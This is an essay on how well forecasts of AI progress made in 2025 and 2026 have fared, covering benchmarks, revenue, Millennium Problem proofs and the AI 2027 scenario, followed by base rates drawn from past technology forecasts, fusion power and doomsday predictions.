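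The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of good timing. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and that o3's score of 24% already exceeded earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

Participants also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three related questions can't establish much about skill. Participants rightly doubted that models would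 help experts invent new threats. The weapons forecast went wrong because they didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which GPT-5.2 seems able to do.

The largest error was in the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Participants also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

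People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were about equally accurate, as the two camps were in the 2022 tournament.

### Forecasts for 2026

A year later, even fairly bold forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd, who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

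The panel as a whole did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast for 2026, made in November or December 2025, as 14%. Todd had forecast 23%. The best system had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon show a similar gap. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Most panelists expected a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion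 by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A score that has risen from 2% to 4% may later rise from 10% to 20% in a similar time, while people would intuitively expect it to rise from 10% to only 12%.

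Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, she picked five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She graded these ten predictions in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

By mid-August AI had beaten a Pokémon game about as quickly as a ten-year-old might, and several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably also make a simple visual novel, a kind of choose-your-own-adventure game. Cotra thought a coherent four-minute video was on track, and couldn't tell whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, AI was still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests or playing a complex new game like a top player. The remaining mathematics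 task was to write a paper good enough for a leading journal. AI agents had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough for publication. Cotra considered this prediction "beaten in spirit".

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. The count alone is less dramatic, since her probabilities imply five successes out of ten by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate, and she had counted three or four. Her time horizon forecast is stronger evidence. In January, according to Planned Obsolescence, her median for the longest task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from just under five hours. By early March, that already seemed too low to her.

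### The AI 2027 scenario

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario gives a sequence of events and few probabilities, so a Brier score doesn't suit it. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, instead measures the pace of real events relative to the scenario. If something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%.

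In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the graders averaged by category to limit its influence. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the rating to between 70 and 90%.

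That range hides some large differences. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. By Todd's account, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario gives its leading company $38 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were behind the scenario in 2025. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects and giving them top priority by the middle of 2026, which hadn't happened. Its authors call public attention to AI their biggest error.

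The most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was among those furthest behind schedule in August. That changed in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to this increase put the measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given such a speed-up under a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model. A forecast's grade can therefore depend heavily on information that companies usually keep private.

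### Famous mathematics problems

Forecasters missed by the widest margin on the Millennium Problems. According to Todd, the more than 1,000 AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind.

LEAP used a broader event, which Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes as "solve or substantially assist in solving". The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030, as Aigazine reported, and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

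Prediction sites gave earlier dates but disagreed with one another. In July 2025, a small market called *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance of this happening from 2025 to 2029, while an identically titled market gave 55%. On Metaculus (2024), the median forecast of 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035, for a stricter question that requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The leading forecasters whom Alexander cites gave their 5% for 2026 that same summer.

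The last column of the table turns each forecast into a constant hazard rate.

| Forecasters | When | Forecast | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| Two small markets | July 2025 | 31% and 55% by the end of 2029 | 8% and 16% |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 20% by 2030 | 4% |
| Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | 50% by December 2035 | 7% |
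| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | About 10% |

LEAP's 4% a year matches the base rate for human mathematicians, who solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute named them in 2000. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their median was roughly what someone would get by counting past solutions and assuming that AI changes nothing.

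AI solved its first Millennium Problem within weeks of the last of these forecasts. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the solutions can sometimes "blow up", meaning a smooth flow develops a point where the equations break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once over about 88 hours, and checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

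Less than eleven weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He guided the search and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code. The software Lean checked the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

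Both results satisfy LEAP's wording, but the outcome would be different under stricter rules. The Riemann proof doesn't count for the Metaculus question, which requires AI to work independently, because Alpöge contributed to it. A strict judge might also hesitate to count the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its public release, but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models.

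A forecast that AI will earn a Millennium Prize would still be unresolved. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize money until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof.

Part of the surprise was that anyone solved one of these problems so soon. In November 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that the next one solved would be solved by AI. They took the possibility of an AI solution seriously, but apparently expected a long wait for any solution. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. He writes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems.

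### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some people expected the mathematics breakthrough too soon. Aidan McLaughlin, writing on X as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* rightly marks this as false. His deadline was about eight months too early, a much smaller error than that of the researchers' median date, which was about 28 years too late. Yet on a Brier score for 2025, McLaughlin would do worse than anyone who had said 1%, including people who thought that AI would never do it.

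Executives have repeatedly set dates that passed without the predicted change:

- Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judges that this was false in any sense that matters when the period ended in September 2025, and doesn't think the number of lines is a useful measure.
- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, which Taylor marks "mostly false". In 2025 he predicted AI "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". That deadline is 31 December 2026.
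- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss.

The Ledger also lists as wrong Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Some forecasts about jobs on social media were bolder. One account predicted that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

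Company leaders' forecasts look better when judged by how late the predicted events came. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they predict within six months tend to happen in six to eighteen. He judged the leaders only a little too optimistic over the 18 months he reviewed.

The best-known early warning about harm came from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In 2025 he said that this seemed to be the year AI would have capabilities that "could cause a very serious incident", with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor rates this "likely false" because there was no strong sign of it. But Brundage was predicting a capability that could cause such an incident, so the absence of an incident doesn't settle whether he was right. OpenAI's decision to raise its weapons rating that year counts somewhat in his favour.

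### Where the pattern holds

The evidence is mixed on whether forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects on the world. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. In newer evidence, only some groups underestimated AI's capabilities. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, but the AI Digest's participants were close on most benchmarks for 2025, and Cotra's forecasts for that year were too high on nearly all of them.

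Whether AI's economic effects have matched forecasts depends on which effect is measured. AI companies' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4% expected in LEAP's forecasts. According to Todd, total output and employment had changed little by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. The boldest forecasts about jobs were wrong. Apparently, AI companies can sell a great deal of AI before the economy has had time to reorganise around it.

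Some dangerous capabilities have arrived earlier than forecasters expected. Participants in the AI Digest survey made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, and they also underestimated how much models would help novices with weapons. In a post about its study of AI-enabled epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI had crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, although most of the biology specialists in the study didn't expect it until 2030. These results cover what AI systems can do in tests, but harm also depends on who uses the systems and how well defences work.

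### How scorecards mislead

The share of predictions that came true depends heavily on who chose them. The Ledger collects the "loudest" public claims. Five of these had a verdict by September 2026, and only one had come true, a forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Loud claims tend to be extreme, while a yearly list can include safer ones. Taylor finds that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but warns that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress.

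Neither hit rate measures calibration, because most of the predictions came without probabilities. Suppose 1,000 people each give a different event a 10% chance, and 100 of the events happen. The group is perfectly calibrated, but readers couldn't learn that from a critic's article about 20 of the failures or an admirer's article about 20 of the successes, even if both articles were accurate.

Timing creates another bias. Graders can tell that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too slow as soon as AI exceeds it, but they usually have to wait for the deadline to tell that it was too fast. Cotra graded her forecasts in August and Todd in October, so both could easily find forecasts for 2026 that were too slow but almost none that were too fast. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 will have this problem for another four years. The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because all its deadlines had passed,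 and it shows a weaker tendency to underestimate progress.

One surprise can also count as several misses on a scorecard. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score rose from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath. A forecaster who didn't expect that model made one mistake but would be marked wrong on both benchmarks. Forecasts about the Olympiad results, FrontierMath and the Millennium Problems overlap in the same way.

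When a forecast is vague, the grader has to decide what it meant. The Ledger marks Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce as a miss, yet the AI Futures Project rated its own forecast "fairly accurate" after writing that coding AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees". Both verdicts are defensible, and some graders try to limit this discretion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to settle.

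### From fast progress to danger

In 2025 Karger and colleagues noted that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This was a reasonable ground for doubting the warnings, but it is weaker now because the panel's forecasts on mathematics, programming and time horizons were too slow, as were those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

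The record also makes Jurkovic's short timeline look less unusual. According to Taylor's collection, his median date in 2025 for the automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and he expected AI to be better than people at more than 95% of intellectual work by the end of 2029. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is earlier still. A reader who dismissed his warning only because such systems seemed decades away should take it more seriously.

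In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that people would by then have irrecoverably lost control of some AI systems. She expected the loss of control to come mainly through automated research, so her numbers imply about a 5% chance of it by the end of the year if that automation happened. When AI reached milestones early, she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

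The questions scored since 2016 hardly test whether capable AI leads to catastrophe. Cybench measures skill in hacking contests, and OpenAI's risk ratings measure what OpenAI believes its models could help people do. The first direct evidence will probably come from smaller disasters, like the one in LEAP's question with the 50-death threshold.

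## Setting a base rate from past technology forecasts

AI has so little history of causing disasters that any base rate has to come from other technologies. Most of the available counts are about capability, and measure how often a technology arrived by the predicted date. Published rates range from 14% to about 80%, depending on which forecasts the researchers counted and how generously they scored them.

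A count is worth more if the person doing it can't steer the result, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Choose the reference class before looking at any results, and write down why the new case belongs in it. "Forecasts of computing technology" and "forecasts of human-level AI" both seem to fit AI in 2030, and they give very different rates.
2. Collect forecasts that people published in advance, from a source that didn't select them for being right or wrong. An old report with a long list of predictions is ideal.
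3. Decide what counts as a hit, including how early or late the event may come.
4. Count, and note how many forecasts nobody could check.
5. Repeat the count for other classes that a reasonable critic might prefer, and report the whole range.

### What researchers have counted

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the study's hit rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to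 ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, ran a larger version of the study for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

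Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents and found that 35% were hits. Accuracy didn't fall for longer-range forecasts this time. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years.

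Two other studies used panels of judges. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For one of the studies, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to mark each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). A forecast passed if its average mark was at least "Okay", the second-best. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). The rate was about 80% in computing and communications and under half in all other fields. The experts gave high marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, and some of their worst marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

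Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted as existing if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. Judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

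| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
| Mullins, 2018 | Technology, 10 years or more | The same | 37% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average mark of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
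| Albright | Computing and communications only | The same | About 80% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | A working system exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Why the rates disagree

The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from different definitions of a hit. Kott and Perconti count a forecast as a hit if the technology exists by the deadline, however early it arrived, while Fye and colleagues count a very early arrival as a miss. Kott and Perconti's figure rises to 81% if every half-right forecast counts as right, and to 89% if a forecast only has to name a line of research that has advanced and still attracts investment.

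The 30% rule can also be generous. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The rule allows an error of more than eight years either way on a 28-year forecast, so this one would count as a hit.

The choice of documents also matters a lot. Fye's 14% and Mullins's 37% are both for long-range technology forecasts scored with the 30% rule. In Mullins's 2018 study, 68% of the checked forecasts in one NASA report were hits, compared with 16% in a 1964 report from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Nearly all the expert forecasts in the study came from that RAND report, so Mullins's conclusion that extending trends works better than asking experts may only reflect one poor report. Scoring individual celebrities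 widens the range further. Luu's *Futurist predictions* puts the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%.

Mullins also estimated that random guesses would score 21% under the 30% rule. According to the study's summary, every method beat guessing, but the expert forecasts scored 17%. The statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better.

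In several of these studies, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily more powerful and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had trends to extend. Extending a trend also worked well for chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to predict, correctly, that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997.

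The 80% rate for computing technologies suits a forecast about a point on a measured trend, and becomes harder to justify as the event gets vaguer. It is harder to justify for human-level AI than for chess, because chess has an agreed rating scale for both programs and people, and general intelligence doesn't.

Vague wording also limits what any of these counts can show. One RAND forecast was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and whether it came true depends on what "reliable" means. Mullins had to leave out more than 300 of 761 usable forecasts, often because there was too little information to check them. The excluded forecasts may have been more or less accurate than the rest.

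Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so their hit rates don't measure calibration. Kahn and Wiener hinted at their confidence by writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser tentatively takes this to mean that they expected that share of the items to come true. If they had given every item 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

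### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

A narrower reference class is past predictions of human-level AI itself. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found 95 predictions since 1950 that gave a date. Fifteen of those dates had already passed, all without human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

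The paper also concluded, because of a mistake, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title.

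Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. Researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The data are sparse, but the people most committed to building human-level AI seem to have expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

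People who make public predictions may also be unusually optimistic. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey that covered many more people than the known public predictions of the time. It suggests that most computer scientists then expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014.

Even a perfect sample would contain no hits, because until human-level AI first arrives, every prediction whose date has passed has failed. Predictions of powered flight had the same record on 16 December 1903, the day before the Wright brothers flew. A reference class like this can show that people tend to predict an event too early, but its hit rate is very weak evidence about whether the next prediction will be right. A better class covers many technologies, some of which have had time to arrive.

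### Late promises and early arrivals

Sceptics often cite technologies that arrived late or never, especially fusion power. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people who made predictions about AI that didn't come true by the dates they set, and 22 of them had expected progress too soon. The list openly includes only failures, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. It also can't show how often forecasters are too optimistic, because a technology that arrives before its predicted date doesn't miss a deadline.

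It is just as easy to list forecasts that underestimated technology. War on the Rocks repeats the story that the head of IBM predicted in 1943 that the world would need perhaps five computers. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight, The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop.

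Nuclear energy also surprised leading authorities. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom five years later. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi then called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it might kill us. Fermi's own team achieved the chain reaction in December 1942. His estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance should sometimes happen, but Rutherford's dismissal didn't allow for any chance that he was wrong.

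Neither list shows how common early arrivals are. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins reported the same in 2018. But Mullins could measure an error in years only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 in the analysis. Many of the other 187 were probably too optimistic. (Some predicted quantities such as national income, where a wrong number doesn't mean that the forecaster was too early.)

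The expert forecasts in that study, nearly all from RAND, were wrong in both directions. Only 19 of the 58 predicted events had happened, but those 19 happened on average about six years earlier than predicted. The direction of error can also depend on the field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

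### Counting years instead of forecasts

A base rate doesn't have to come from forecasts at all. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. For an event that has never happened, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts by considering every value of that chance equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

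m / (n + m + 1).

AI research got its name and first workshop in 1956, so it has gone 70 years without producing human-level AI, in the strict sense of a system that matches people at every mental task. The chance of it not arriving in the next four years is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75, which simplifies to 71/75. That leaves a 4/75 chance, or about 5%, that it arrives by the end of 2030.

The rule gives absurd results for a young field. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, corrected this in a 2021 report by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, p. The formula becomes

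m / (n + m + 1/p − 1),

which is Laplace's rule when p is 1/2. Davidson chose p by considering, among other things, how often ambitious research programmes reach their goals and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. He called the results "semi-informative priors", because they use this general information but ignore what AI systems can do. For a single year he favoured a p of about 1/300, which lowers the four-year chance from 5% to 1% (4/373).

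Years may also be the wrong unit for a base rate. *Futurism’s Track Record* advises forecasters to look at trends in many inputs to innovation, not just the time that has passed. A year in which 10,000 people work on a problem surely offers more chances of success than a year in which 50 do. Davidson therefore also counted growth in research effort and computing power.

The table uses made-up but plausible inputs to show how much this choice can matter. The second row divides all AI research so far into 70 equal units and assumes the next four years will add 28 more, so the total grows by about 9% a year. The third row assumes the computing power used for the largest AI system has doubled 70 times since the 1950s and will double eight more times by the end of 2030.

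| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Next four years | Chance with p = 1/2 | Chance with p = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 4 | 5% | 1% |
| A unit of research effort | 70 | 28 | 28% | 7% |
| A doubling of computing power | 70 | 8 | 10% | 2% |

A forecaster should choose a different p for each row, since the first doubling of computing power may be less promising than the first year of research. Davidson combined several versions and got about an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036.

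A reader could also start from a specific forecast, such as the AI Futures Project's prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and apply Fye's 38 to 39% success rate for short-range forecasts. That rate is a little low for a question about 2030, because the 30% rule counts a one-year forecast as correct only if it comes true within about four months of its date. An AI researcher that arrived two years late would still arrive by 2030.

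The defensible base rates for human-level AI by the end of 2030 therefore run from about 1% to about 40%. Anyone who quotes only the 5% leaves out that it depends on using years as the unit and Laplace's p. Base rates in this range neither rule the event out nor make it likely, so forecasts also have to rely a good deal on evidence about what AI systems can do now.

### Past predictions of the end of the world

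Sceptics often estimate the danger itself from past predictions of the world's end, all of which have failed. Shendruk gives religious examples, and Recht adds scientific ones, such as *The Population Bomb*, where the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

Ehrlich's failure is a fair test of his method, because many people would have survived a worldwide famine and could have confirmed that he was right. Recht also cites *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that presented the World3 simulation, but two of the three forecasts from it that Mullins checked were correct. Even if a model is right about ordinary quantities for decades, we may still not know whether the collapse it predicts will happen.

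Predictions of human extinction are different, because anyone alive to check them will find that they all failed, however great the danger was. Suppose people had made 50 such predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. Humanity would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of surviving them all, but if it did, historians would find 50 failed predictions, just as they would if the predictions had been baseless.

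Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can still learn from such a record. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen. Although the prisoner could never have observed his own death, he would be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. By this reasoning, a long run of survival is evidence of safety, and so is reaching 2030 without a catastrophe. Others reply that survivors can't treat their survival as evidence of safety rather than luck, because they were bound to observe it in either case.

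On either view, surviving a date that somebody calculated from scripture is no evidence about the danger of a new technology, because there was no danger on that date. The failed predictions show that scripture and numerology are bad ways to predict the end of the world, but warnings about AI reach the same conclusion by other methods.

An equally reasonable reference class is scientists' warnings about physical processes they were studying. That class includes at least one clear success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases.

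Survivors can also estimate the risk of a catastrophe by counting near misses. Suppose that early-warning systems produced five serious false alarms of nuclear attack in 50 years, and that each had a 4% chance of starting a war. The implied risk is 0.4% a year, even though the war never happened. The same calculation would work for AI if people agreed beforehand on what counts as a near miss. However, the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe would still be an intuitive probability.

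## Fusion power as a test of the base-rate method

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Scientists have been trying to generate electricity from it since the 1950s, but nobody has built a fusion power plant. According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. People who doubt AI timelines often repeat it, so we need to know how bad the fusion forecasts were, and why.

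In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) gives a more precise version of the joke, based on 60 years of listening to briefings. When the research was 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and after 30 years it was 30 years away. Laplace's rule produces the same pattern, because after n years without success it gives a 50% chance of success within the next n + 1 years. Someone who knew only how long people had been trying would therefore expect to wait about as long again, and would push the date back every year. The receding date suggests that forecasters' knowledge of fusion helped them predict the date little better than counting years would have, though it doesn't prove that they were careless.

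### How many years away?

Turchi relied on memory, but Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected published estimates for *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and selected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022, including technical reports and conference papers. They recorded estimates of how long fusion would take, using the midpoint of any range. They then separated estimates for a demonstration plant that sends power to the grid from those for a commercial plant, judging from context where the wording was unclear. Some publications gave more than one estimate, so the sample contains 23 for a demonstration plant and 26 for a commercial one.

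The curves that Takeda and colleagues fitted to these numbers rise and then fall. The expected wait peaks at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant and at 53 years in 2001 for a commercial one. Using the curve for the demonstration plant, they conclude that scientists thought fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They call the joke wrong, "technically speaking", and say that progress is accelerating.

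A shrinking predicted wait for fusion power doesn't by itself show success, because nobody can check a forecast until it has a date. The table gives each forecast a date by adding the wait to the year it was counted from.

| Year | Expected wait | Implied date of first power | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | About 2012 | Wrong |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | About 2031 | Open |
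| 2013 | 27.8 years | About 2041 | Open |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | About 2041 | Open |

When a project is on schedule, its expected completion date stays the same and the remaining wait shrinks by one year every year. The forecast date for fusion power slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by another 10 in the second, and stopped moving only after 2013. One of the four forecast dates has passed without being met and the other three are still in the future, so it is too early to say whether the forecasts have improved.

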